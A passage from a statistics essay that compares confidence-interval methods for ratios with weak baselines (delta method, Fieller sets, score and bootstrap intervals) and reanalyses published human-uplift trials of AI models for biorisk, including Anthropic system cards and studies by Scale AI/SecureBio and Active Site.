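| Time or compute cost | Floor above zero | No 1/r² tail |
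| Fixed reference score | Constant | No 1/r² tail |

The typical AI uplift ratio divides one success rate or average mark by another, so it has the heavy tail only over a limited range. In the example with z = 2, the normal model was accurate up to about 2.5 times the true ratio but greatly overestimated the chance of much larger ratios. K is therefore a reasonable warning that a baseline is too weak to divide by, but it doesn't predict how often a real trial will report a ratio in the hundreds. For a small trial scored by successes, the probability that the control group has no successes is more useful.

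## Confidence intervals for a ratio with a weak baseline

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true ratios compatible with the one a study measured. The method used to calculate it should capture the true ratio in 95% of repeats of the study, and the percentage it actually captures is its coverage. R has no mean, but a confidence interval is still possible because its target is μ_T/μ_C, which is defined unless the true baseline is zero. However, some standard methods fall well short of 95% coverage when the baseline is weak.

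### The delta method

The delta method replaces the curve T/C with a straight-line approximation around the true scores:

T/C ≈ μ_T/μ_C + (T − μ_T)/μ_C − μ_T(C − μ_C)/μ_C².

The right-hand side is a constant plus two normal errors, so its variance is easy to calculate. Analysts don't know the true scores and put the observed ones in their place, which gives the standard error

s = (1/|C|) · √(σ_T² − 2Rρσ_Tσ_C + R²σ_C²)

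and the interval R ± 1.96s. For independent scores, s is the usual error-propagation formula.

The delta-method interval is finite for any observed baseline other than exactly zero because it uses a straight-line approximation to the ratio, taken at the observed baseline. As the baseline falls from its observed value to zero, the approximation only doubles, while the true ratio grows without limit.

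Suppose a study measures a treatment score of 0.40 and a baseline of 0.10, with independent standard errors of 0.05. The ratio is 4, s is 2.06, and the interval runs from −0.04 to 8.0. The lower limit is misleading because it puts 1, which would mean no effect, inside the interval, even though the absolute uplift of 30 points is 4.2 times its standard error. The upper limit should be much higher, because a true baseline of 0.05, only one standard error below the observed one, is enough to give a true ratio of 8.

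A cruder method treats the baseline as exact and gives an interval of 3.0 to 5.0 for the same data. *Ratios* calls this the zero-variance method and advises against it. In its simulations, the method failed when the denominator had more noise relative to its size than the numerator did, which is usually the case in a successful uplift study.

### Fieller's set

Fieller's method avoids the approximation by testing each possible ratio r separately. T − rC is normal, as in Hinkley's approximation, and its mean is zero if r is the true ratio. The test therefore keeps r if T − rC lies within 1.96 standard deviations of zero:

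|T − rC| ≤ q · √(σ_T² − 2rρσ_Tσ_C + r²σ_C²), with q = 1.96.

The Fieller set contains every r that passes. The true ratio passes in 95% of repeats, so the coverage is exactly 95% however weak the baseline is. (If the study has to estimate its standard errors from few observations, a larger value from Student's t-distribution replaces 1.96.)

The delta interval comes from almost the same inequality, but with the observed ratio R in place of r under the square root. The right-hand side therefore stays fixed as r grows, and every sufficiently large r violates the inequality. In Fieller's version both sides grow in proportion to r, so large ratios can satisfy it.

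Squaring the inequality gives a quadratic in r:

(C² − q²σ_C²)r² − 2(TC − q²ρσ_Tσ_C)r + (T² − q²σ_T²) ≤ 0.

The coefficient of r² is positive exactly when the baseline is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The curve then opens upwards, and the set is the interval between its two roots. If the coefficient is negative, the curve opens downwards, and the set is everything outside the two roots or, if there are no roots, the whole line. With independent errors, the set is the whole line when (T/σ_T)² + (C/σ_C)² is below q² (about 3.84), which means both scores are within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

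For a bounded case, take T = 0.40 and C = 0.25 with standard errors of 0.05. The quadratic is

0.0529r² − 0.2r + 0.1504 ≤ 0,

and its roots are 1.04 and 2.7. Lowering the baseline to 0.05 changes it to

−0.0071r² − 0.04r + 0.1504 ≤ 0.

The roots are now −8.2 and 2.6, and the confidence set is every ratio outside that range. True exam scores can't be negative, so the set reduces to ratios of at least 2.6.

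| Treatment score | Baseline | Baseline / standard error | Observed ratio | Delta interval | Fieller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.9 to 2.3 | 1.04 to 2.7 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 2 | 4 | −0.04 to 8.0 | 1.9 to 200 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 1 | 8 | −7.8 to 24 | 2.6 and above, −8.2 and below |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.6 | −2.1 to 5.3 | every number |

Upper limits as large as the 200 in the second row also occur with real data. *Ratios* reanalyses a published experiment in which the denominator was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's upper limit was 498, while every other method gave a limit below 10.

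von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, show that the method has a simple picture. Plot the two scores as a point, with the baseline on the horizontal axis, and draw an ellipse around it to represent the noise. A ratio is the slope of a line through the origin, and the Fieller set contains the slopes of all lines that touch the ellipse. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, some of those lines are arbitrarily steep. If it contains the origin, every line touches it.

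### Agreement with the exact distribution

*The Distribution of the Ratio of Normal Random Variables* (Kordas and Petrakos, 2017) compares Fieller's bounds with the exact density of the ratio. It uses five eighteenth-century measurements of the length of a degree of latitude to estimate how flat the Earth is at the poles. The estimated ratio was 235, compared with a modern value of 297, and its denominator was 4.6 standard errors above zero.

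With the standard errors treated as known, the Fieller bounds were 165 and 409. The exact density, computed with the estimates in place of the true values, had 95.0% of its probability between them. Allowing for standard errors estimated from only five points widened the bounds to 139 and 755, and the corresponding exact density again had 95.0% of its probability between them. The delta interval, also allowing for the estimated standard errors, was 73 to 398.

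This agreement follows from Hinkley's approximation. Setting the fraction inside Φ to −1.96 and +1.96 gives Fieller's endpoints, so the probability between them is 95% if negative denominators are rare. When the treatment score is almost never negative, the agreement also holds for unbounded sets. In the third row of the table, the excluded interval from −8.2 to 2.6 contains 5% of the probability.

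### How often each method fails

In the next table, the true treatment score is 0.40, both standard errors are 0.05, and the true baseline varies. Fieller's set contains the true ratio in 95% of repeats in every row.

| True z | True ratio | Delta interval contains the true ratio | Fieller set is unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | 34% | 95% |
| 1 | 8 | 82% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 89% | 48% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 92% | 15% |
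| 5 | 1.6 | 94% | 0.1% |

When z is at least 2, nearly all the delta-method intervals that miss the true ratio fall below it. Overestimating the baseline lowers R and shrinks s, so the interval is both too low and too narrow.

*Ratios* accepts the delta method when the baseline's mean is more than three times its standard error (z > 3). That rule is reasonable for overall coverage, but at z = 3 the true ratio lies above the interval's upper limit in about 8% of repeats instead of the intended 2.5%. This difference matters to anyone using the interval to argue that uplift is below a risk threshold.

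### Why a guaranteed interval can't always be finite

No confidence interval method for the ratio of two normal means can guarantee coverage and always return finite limits. Koschat (1987) proved this in *A Characterization of the Fieller Solution* and also showed that, within a large class of sensible methods, only Fieller's has exact coverage. *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter* (Gleser and Hwang, 1987) proves that, for a class of problems that includes ratios, no confidence interval has both positive guaranteed coverage and a finite expected length.

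A method that always returns a finite interval has a guaranteed coverage of zero, because a zero baseline and a tiny positive one produce nearly the same data but imply completely different ratios. Suppose the true treatment score is 0.40 and the true baseline is exactly zero. Some number M, perhaps enormous, exceeds the interval's upper limit in 99% of repeats. If the true baseline is instead a positive value so small that 0.40 divided by it is greater than M, the data hardly change, so the upper limit is still below M and the interval misses the true ratio in about 99% of repeats. The same argument works for any share of repeats below 100%.

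*Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* (Dufour, 1997) extends the result to more models. As the true parameter values approach a point where the data no longer determine the ratio, the probability that a valid confidence set is unbounded must approach the confidence level. Under Dufour's conditions, the set must also have some chance of being unbounded at all other parameter values. Correcting the standard errors or bootstrapping therefore can't fix a method that always gives finite limits.

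A larger sample doesn't remove the problem either. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, point out that in related models, confidence sets of finite diameter have a minimum coverage of zero at every fixed sample size. Adding participants raises z for any given baseline, so the failures move to baselines even closer to zero.

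The theorem doesn't apply if the true baseline has a known floor, such as an expected score of 25% from random guessing on a four-option test.

### Are unbounded sets useful?

A decision-maker could fairly object that an unbounded confidence set is useless, since it can't show whether an AI system multiplies performance by 5 or by 5,000. Galeone and Pollastri recommend a different method partly because its intervals are always bounded. Hirschberg and Lye (2011) say in *Two Geometric Representations of Confidence Intervals for Ratios of Linear Combinations* that researchers seldom use Fieller's method despite its advantages, and suggest that researchers lack an intuition for how it works and how to interpret its unbounded intervals.

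*Ratios* replies that an unbounded set simply follows from estimating this ratio. The unbounded set correctly reflects that the study has not distinguished the baseline from zero. A finite upper limit would require something beyond the data, such as an assumption about the smallest plausible baseline.

An unbounded set can also be enough to make a decision. In the example with a baseline of 0.05, the Fieller set excludes every positive ratio below 2.6. If a company's safety policy requires action at a twofold uplift, the company has enough evidence to act. The delta interval for the same data includes 1, which would suggest that the study found no evidence of uplift. But if the policy requires evidence that uplift is below tenfold, the study doesn't provide it, and the company needs a better baseline or a different measure.

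Reporting the ratio only when its confidence set is bounded can also reduce coverage. Tsao (1998), in *Conditional coverage probability of confidence intervals in errors-in-variables and related models*, shows that the minimum coverage of Fieller's sets is zero when only bounded sets are counted. For a true treatment score of 0.40, the bounded sets contain the true ratio about 84% of the time at z = 1 but only about 13% of the time at z = 0.1. When the true baseline is close to zero, the set is bounded only if noise pushes the measured baseline well above or well below zero.

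### Fieller intervals in current practice

Meta used Fieller's theorem to evaluate the chatbots it runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe week-long experiments that randomly assigned users to a new model or the current one. They report the percentage lift, or relative improvement, in two measures of engagement. They chose Fieller intervals because a symmetric normal approximation can be unreliable when the denominator is uncertain or the distribution is skewed. They also calculated each variance from user-level totals to account for the grouping of observations by user.

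The paper's baselines are strong enough that the choice of method makes little difference. For one model, the lift in engagement depth was 1.38%, with confidence limits 4.41 points below and 4.62 points above it. That slight asymmetry implies a control mean about 60 standard errors above zero, and the delta method would have moved each limit by only about 0.1 points. The paper is a good precedent for the method it uses, but it doesn't show how developers handle a weak baseline.

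Statsig's *Fieller Intervals*, a help page for a commercial experimentation platform, covers that case. The platform first checks whether the control mean differs significantly from zero. If it doesn't, which happens in fewer than 5% of comparisons, the platform treats the interval as unbounded and displays the observed lift. Displaying the lower limit as well would be more informative, because the observed lift is least reliable in these cases.

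### Success counts

Fieller's method needs a trustworthy standard error for the baseline, and a handful of successes doesn't provide one. Methods designed for counts work better.

The log-ratio interval, also called the Katz interval, applies the delta method to ln R instead of R. If k of n people succeed, the variance of the logarithm of the success rate is approximately (1 − p)/(np), which the data estimate as 1/k − 1/n. Adding the two groups gives

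SE(ln R) = √(1/k_T − 1/n_T + 1/k_C − 1/n_C),

and the interval runs from R/e^(1.96 SE) to R·e^(1.96 SE). It can't include negative ratios, and its upper arm is longer than its lower one, as it should be. But the formula divides by k_C, so it fails when the control group has no successes.

Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, point out that, oddly, a fall in risk from 10% to 1% can count as strong evidence, while a fall from 10% to 0% in a study of the same size yields no interval. They add that the normal approximation generally needs at least 5 or 10 events in each cell of the table. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, also find that the log-ratio interval performs poorly unless the sample is large.

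Score intervals, like Fieller's, come from testing each r, but the noise is recalculated for every r. The method finds the success rates that best fit the data while satisfying p_T = r·p_C, then uses them to calculate the standard error of the observed difference T − rC. The interval includes r if this difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. GraphPad, which makes the statistics program Prism, recommends a score interval over the log-ratio interval as more accurate, and Laud (2021) provides free software for several versions.

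The table compares the methods for 40 successes out of 100 in the treatment group and varying numbers of successes out of 100 in the control group.

| Control successes | Observed ratio | Log-ratio interval | Score interval | Fieller set, positive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 3.3 to 19 | 3.5 to 19 | 4.0 to 55 |
| 1 | 40 | 5.6 to 285 | 7.2 to 229 | 13 and above |
| 0 | infinite | none | 11 and above | empty |

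With five control successes, Fieller's upper limit is too high. A true ratio of 55 would mean a baseline of about 0.7%, which would produce five or more successes in only about one study in 1,000. The limit is too high because Fieller's method keeps the baseline's standard error fixed, whereas the noise in a success rate shrinks as the rate falls.

With one baseline success, the Fieller set's lower limit is too high. The set excludes a ratio of 10, which would mean a baseline of 4%, even though 9% of studies with a 4% baseline would have one success or none. With no baseline successes, the baseline's estimated standard error is zero and the method rejects every ratio. The score interval still gives a useful lower limit of about 11.

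These count methods assume independent answers. If each participant answers many questions, an analyst can use Fieller's method with a standard error that accounts for the grouping of answers by participant, as long as the control group has enough successes to estimate that error.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap simulates repeats of a study by drawing people at random from the original sample, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the old one. The analyst calculates the ratio in each of several thousand resamples and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the 95% confidence interval. The method is attractive for complicated scores because it needs no formula for the standard error.

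Suppose k of the n people in the control group succeeded. Each draw misses all of them with probability 1 − k/n, so a resample contains no control success with probability

(1 − k/n)^n ≈ e^(−k).

| Control successes observed | Resamples with no control success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

A resample with some treatment successes but no control successes has an infinite ratio. If more than 2.5% of resamples have infinite ratios, the 97.5th percentile is infinite too. The upper limit of a 95% interval is therefore infinite when the control group has three or fewer successes, except in very small groups, where the share of resamples with no control successes can fall below 2.5%. (With three successes among ten people, it is still 2.8%.) Drawing more resamples doesn't help, because that share depends on the number of control successes and hardly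 at all on the number of resamples.

Software that silently drops the resamples where the division fails also removes the infinite upper limit, which would at least have served as a warning. With 40 successes out of 100 against 1 out of 100 in the control group, the remaining resamples give an upper limit just under 50, compared with 229 from the score interval. The resampling limit is finite only because every remaining baseline is at least 1 in 100. If the control group had no successes, the division would fail in every resample.

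For graded scores, resampled baselines are rarely exactly zero, so the bootstrap nearly always gives finite limits and Gleser and Hwang's result applies. Von Luxburg and Franz recommend against resampling the ratio directly. Hwang's alternative is to resample the test statistic for T − rC, use the resulting critical value in place of 1.96, and then solve Fieller's quadratic.

von Luxburg and Franz also justify a simpler method, which is to calculate a separate interval for each score and divide one interval by the other. If each has 97.5% coverage, the result has at least 95%. For scores of 0.40 and 0.25 with standard errors of 0.05, it gives 0.8 to 3.7, noticeably wider than Fieller's 1.04 to 2.7. The advantage is that readers can do it themselves whenever a paper reports an error bar for each group.

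| Method | Main assumption | Behaviour near a zero baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | The ratio is nearly a straight line over the plausible range of scores | Finite, with an upper limit that is often too low |
| Fieller's set | Normal scores with reliable standard errors | Unbounded when the baseline is not significantly different from zero |
| Log-ratio interval | Independent successes, with at least 5 to 10 in each group | Very wide with one success, and fails with none |
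| Score interval | Independent successes in samples that are not very small | No upper limit when there are no control successes, but a useful lower limit |
| Percentile bootstrap | Resamples behave like real repeats | Infinite upper limit with one to three control successes, but usually finite and unreliable for graded scores |
| One interval divided by another | A valid interval for each score | Unbounded when the baseline's interval includes zero |

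## Published AI uplift ratios examined

Few AI companies have published human uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), based on a July 2025 survey of seven companies, lists one trial by Anthropic and none by the other six. Two larger studies from outside those companies followed in February 2026, one by Scale AI and SecureBio and one by Active Site. All three studies include enough data to estimate how far the baseline was from zero.

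### Anthropic's Claude 4 trial

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for a biosecurity scenario. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

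| Group | Average score | Reported uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

(The rounded scores give 1.68 and 2.52, so Anthropic presumably divided unrounded ones.)

Anthropic judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", the capability level that calls for stricter safeguards. It released Opus 4 with those safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action" and Sonnet 4 without them. Anthropic based the decision on the trial and other evidence, including automated tests and interviews in which biosecurity experts probed the models.

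Anthropic attached several caveats to the figures. Written plans are a much weaker proxy for real-world scenarios than the ratio suggests, because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. The Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic was also unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift.

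### Three readings of ±13%

Anthropic doesn't explain the ± in its description of the trial or in the figure caption. It could be a standard error, the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, or the standard deviation of individual scores. The next table gives results for all three readings, assuming independent normal means and, for the last reading, nine people per group. The two percentage columns show how often the ratio from a repeat of the trial would exceed each cut-off if the reported scores were the true ones. The Fieller sets exclude negative ratios.

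| Meaning of ± | Standard error of the baseline | z | Opus 4 above 2.8× | Opus 4 above 5× | Fieller set, Opus 4 | Fieller set, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 13 points | 1.9 | 40% | 15% | 1.05 and above | 0.6 and above |
| 95% half-width | 6.6 points | 3.8 | 36% | 3% | 1.6 to 5.4 | 1.0 to 3.6 |
| Standard deviation | 4.3 points | 5.8 | 29% | 0.3% | 1.8 to 3.9 | 1.2 to 2.6 |

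The heavy tail matters only under the first reading, where the baseline isn't significantly different from zero and the data put no upper limit on the ratio. That reading is hard to believe, because a standard error of 13 points with nine people implies that individual control scores had a standard deviation of about 39 points. The maximum for scores between 0 and 100% with an average of 25% is about 43 points, which occurs when a quarter of the people get full marks and everyone else gets zero. Full marks don't fit well with a trial in which every plan had critical failures. The other two readings imply standard deviations of about 20 and 13 points, both ordinary for a graded exam.

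Another table in the same system card gives a weak clue to what the ± means in the uplift trial. Anthropic tested how often Opus 4 refuses harmful requests, using what it describes as tens of thousands of prompts per model, and reported 97.92% ± 0.40% in one mode and 98.94% ± 0.26% in the other. If the prompts were independent, those figures would correspond to about 2,800 prompts in total with the ± as a standard error, or about 11,000 with it as a 95% half-width. The larger number is closer to Anthropic's description. But many of the prompts were translations of each other, which makes the error larger than the simple formula implies, and a different team may have analysed the uplift trial.

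The half-width reading is therefore the best guess, and the standard deviation reading is a close second. Both still slightly understate the uncertainty if Anthropic estimated the errors from so few people. Replacing 1.96 with the value from Student's t-distribution widens the last Opus 4 interval from 1.8–3.9 to 1.8–4.1.

### What the noise does to the cut-offs

Under the two plausible readings, few repeats would cross the upper cut-off of 5 by chance. The lower cut-off of 2.8 is much less secure. All three Fieller sets for Opus 4 include it, and between 29% and 40% of repeats would land above it. A study would need far more people to place a true ratio of 2.52 (scores of 63% and 25%) reliably below 2.8. For the expected result to be significantly below 2.8, it would need about 120 people per group if individual scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, or about 270 if the standard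 deviation is 20 points.

A company that applied the rule mechanically could also make the opposite and more dangerous mistake of classifying a model at the upper cut-off as acceptable. Suppose the true scores were 63% and 12.6%, a ratio of exactly 5. A trial with the same standard errors would still give a ratio of 2.8 or less, which the rule treats as acceptable, in about 8% of repeats under the half-width reading, 1.6% under the standard deviation reading and 24% under the standard error reading.

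Although a ratio of 2.53 is below the 2.8 threshold, Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the risk, and the intervals support that decision however the ± is read. The conclusion on Sonnet 4 is less statistically secure, because its interval excludes 2.8 only if the ± is a standard deviation. If the ± is a 95% half-width, the interval extends to 3.6, and the case for the lower safeguards must rest on the other tests.

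Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found a different problem with the upper cut-off. Five times a baseline of 25% is 125%, so if scores can't exceed 100%, no model could reach the cut-off. They note that Anthropic doesn't state the range of possible scores, so the cut-off might make sense on another scale.

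If the scale does stop at 100%, the ratio can reach 5 only if the control group averages 20% or less. With a treatment score of 63%, the control group would have to average 12.6%, half its actual score. So if a repeat of this trial crossed the upper cut-off, it would be mainly because the control group did badly.

Anthropic gave an alternative form of the upper cut-off, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term. Ho and Berg suggest that it may mean the difference between the two scores divided by the treatment score. That quantity equals 1 − 1/R, so a cut-off of 0.8 would be equivalent to a ratio R of at least 5. If raw uplift is instead the treatment score minus the baseline, reaching 0.8 from a baseline of 25% would require a treatment score of 105%.

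Ho and Berg also object that Anthropic hasn't published the rubric, so outsiders can't tell what a score of 25% represents. The rubric affects the ratio, so the 1.53× uplift Anthropic gives for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under Deloitte's updated rubric isn't directly comparable with a figure from before the update. Ho and Berg still concluded that the stricter safeguards for Opus 4 were largely justified, because the evidence was too weak to rule the risk out. Anthropic's numbers attract criticism partly because it published them. Ho and Berg also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk thresholds for their own evaluations.

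### Later system cards

In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported another ratio, from a harder written task for people with PhD-level expertise. The company had registered two warning signs in advance: an uplift ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18 in the group with AI. The group with AI scored 0.668 and averaged 5.8 critical failures, and the uplift ratio was 1.97×.

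Anthropic states the treatment score and the ratio in the text but leaves out the control score, the number of participants and any measure of uncertainty. Dividing the treatment score by the ratio gives the control score.

| Model | Treatment score | Reported ratio | Implied control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32× | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82× | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97× | 0.34 |

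Opus 4.5's uplift ratio of 1.97 was just below the cut-off of 2. The control group was small, and its implied average score was 0.339. An average below 0.334, half a percentage point lower, would have put the ratio above 2. If the true ratio is 1.97, nearly half of all repeats would cross the cut-off, whatever the exact standard errors are.

The heavy tail contributes almost nothing to this problem. If the control mean had the same standard error as under either plausible reading of the Claude 4 trial, its z would be between 5 and 8. The problem comes from ordinary noise in a result close to a sharp threshold, and it would also affect a difference or a plain average.

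The baselines also differed because participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, and the control group with more time scored higher. Anthropic therefore correctly divided each treatment score by the control score from the same trial. Dividing the Opus 4.5 treatment score by the Opus 4 control score would have raised the ratio to about 2.4×, above the cut-off.

By February 2026 the ratio was less prominent. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a trial in which 20 PhD molecular biologists wrote reports over three days, some with AI and some without. Anthropic had registered a different criterion for this trial, which required a significant difference between the groups and full success by at least some participants. The group with AI scored about twice as high as the control group ("~2×"), but experts judged that no plan was both highly creative and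 likely to succeed.

For the protocol-writing task, the same card gives average scores and critical failures but no ratio. It also lists Opus 4.5 at 0.61, down from 0.668 three months earlier. That drop of about 0.06 is more than ten times the margin by which Opus 4.5 had missed the cut-off, but the earlier ratio can't be updated without knowing whether the control score also changed.

The criterion for this task now uses only the number of critical failures in the group with AI. After consulting experts, Anthropic lowered the threshold for concern from 4.5 failures to 1.8. Using only the AI group removes the noisy denominator, but it also removes the comparison with a control group, so crossing the threshold would no longer show that the AI system caused the good performance.

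According to *Section 2*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, people working with that model averaged 4.3 critical failures. That would have counted as a warning sign under the November 2025 rule but not under the February 2026 one. The summary also gives a control score of 0.27 and a score of 0.68 for the model run as an agent. The agent's score is about 2.5 times the control score, but this isn't a human uplift ratio because the agent's score doesn't measure people working with the model. *Section 2* also reports that the company's revised safety policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall judgement.

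Later cards open with conclusions stated in words. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and that Sonnet 5 gives "limited" uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons.

The staff surveys still report ratios, with respondents estimating how much a model raises their own productivity. In the Opus 4.6 survey, 16 people gave answers between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Removing a single answer of 700% would lower the mean to about 115%. In the Opus 4.5 survey of 18 people, the median was also 100%, but the mean was 220%. The formula for K doesn't apply to these answers because they are personal estimates against an imagined baseline.

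### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, gave novices questions from eight sets of biology tasks, with time limits between 1.5 and 13 hours. Everyone could search the internet, and the treatment group could also use several leading AI models side by side. A cohort of ten answered the written questions, alternating between conditions, and a randomly assigned cohort of 47 worked on coding tasks.

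The headline figure of 4.16× (interval 2.63 to 6.87) appears to be an odds ratio. It lies close to the middle of its interval on a logarithmic scale, as expected from a model of log-odds. The paper also reports that adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, an uplift ratio near 3.4.

An odds ratio converts to an uplift ratio through the baseline:

R = OR / (1 − C + C · OR).

With C at 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 converts to an uplift ratio of 3.6, with an interval of 2.4 to 5.3 if the baseline is treated as known. Rounding in the two accuracies explains the gap between 3.4 and 3.6. The headline figure is therefore roughly 15 to 20% too high as a multiplier. The evidence for a large effect is still strong, because even the lower end of the converted interval is well above 1.

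Zhang and colleagues don't state which model produced the interval. They describe logistic models for their analysis of how participants wrote and behaved. Those models allow for differences between participants and between questions, and each interval comes from 2,000 simulated draws. A similar model would explain the odds ratio and the reference to adjusted accuracy. It isn't clear whether the interval accounts for the fact that ten people supplied most of the answers.

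The results for individual task sets vary far more than the headline suggests.

| Task set | Control | With AI | Uplift ratio | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 | +22.6 points |
| ABC-Bench, one coding task | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 | +61.1 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 | +30.9 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 | −4.8 points |
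| ABC-Bench, another coding task | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the pathogen test, at nearly 4×, as the most extreme case, but the virology test has a higher ratio and the first coding task has a larger absolute uplift. The virology test ranks first only by ratio, because it has the lowest baseline above zero.

That baseline comes from very few correct answers. The virology test had 60 questions and two participants per question. If one participant had AI and the other didn't, the control group gave about 60 answers and got about three right. The baseline's z is then 1.8, and a rough log-ratio interval for the uplift ratio of 5.4 is 1.7 to 17. If each group had two participants per question, z is 2.5 and the interval is 2.4 to 12. Both calculations assume independent answers, but the answers came from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is greater. For the 40-question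 pathogen test, z is 2.2 with one control participant per question and 3.0 with two.

The first coding task probably has an even weaker baseline. It had fifteen participants, and the scores of 0.167 and 0.778 match one success among six people and seven among nine. If those are the counts, one more success in the control group would have halved the ratio from 4.7 to 2.3, and one fewer would have made it infinite. With these counts, a log-ratio interval runs from 0.75 to 29.

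The control score in Long-Form Virology, by contrast, was 0.58, high enough that dividing by it does little to distort the ratio, so a small denominator doesn't explain the weak result. That score reflects the researchers' decision to give everyone the key scientific paper for the task, which they think also reduced the advantage of having AI.

Pooling all the task sets on the odds scale was a sensible way to handle these differences. It lets the sets with more correct control answers contribute most of the information, and it avoids averaging a ratio of 5.4 based on perhaps three correct answers with a ratio of 0.9 based on a well-measured baseline.

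### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial of practical laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Assessors didn't know which group had produced the results. The main outcome was completing a core workflow of three tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 people completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without AI (6.6%).

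The uplift ratio is 0.79. The researchers give a score interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The control group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than the AI group's.

With five successes among 76 people, the baseline precision is 2.3. This is low for a trial of this size, and the researchers hadn't planned for it.

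| | Control | With AI | Uplift ratio | z with 76 control participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 2.3 |

The tasks were much harder for novices than pilot testing had suggested. The researchers calculate that, at the observed control rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting one of 3. Failing to find a significant effect is therefore weak evidence against a twofold uplift.

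Two features of this trial limit the tail, although a z of 2.3 would normally raise concern about it. First, only about 0.6% of repeats would have no control successes, so an infinite ratio is possible but rare. Second, the treatment group also had few successes, and four treatment successes with one control success would give a ratio of only 3.9. Under the normal model, K is about 0.05, compared with 0.43 in the running example.

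One of the individual tasks had a much higher baseline: 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a ratio of 1.25. The baseline's z is 9.7, and a log-ratio interval for the ratio runs from 0.97 to 1.60. For the same people in the same trial, the upper limit was 3.3 times the estimate on the hard outcome and 1.3 times on the easy one.

After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to success and failure on all five laboratory tasks, including two outside the core workflow. The model let the AI effect vary by task while pulling the estimates towards a common average, and it allowed for differences in participants' skill. For a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, the estimated uplift ratio was 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1.

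This estimate concerns success on a typical single task, whereas the 0.79 concerns completing three tasks in one workflow, so the two don't conflict. Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence. Success rates with AI were higher on four of the five tasks, and the pooled model reflects that pattern.

Pooling narrows the interval by including outcomes with stronger baselines, but it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to improve estimates for another. Five tasks provide little evidence about how much the effect varies between tasks, so how far the interval extends depends partly on the prior distribution. The researchers conclude that effects above 2.6-fold are unlikely for a typical task. That conclusion is reasonable for novices using mid-2025 models, but the researchers warn against treating 2.6-fold as a worst-case estimate.

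### Heavy tails and ordinary noise

A ratio can have a wide interval without having a heavy tail. To help distinguish the two, the table compares how often a repeat would give more than twice the true ratio, which ordinary noise can cause, with how often it would give more than ten times the true ratio. It covers the results that give enough detail and treats the reported scores as the true ones. The calculations use the normal model for the Claude 4 trial and independent successes for the others, assuming one control answer per question in the virology test.

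| Result | z | More than twice the true ratio | More than ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, ± as standard error | 1.9 | 15% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4, ± as 95% half-width | 3.8 | 3% | 0.03% |
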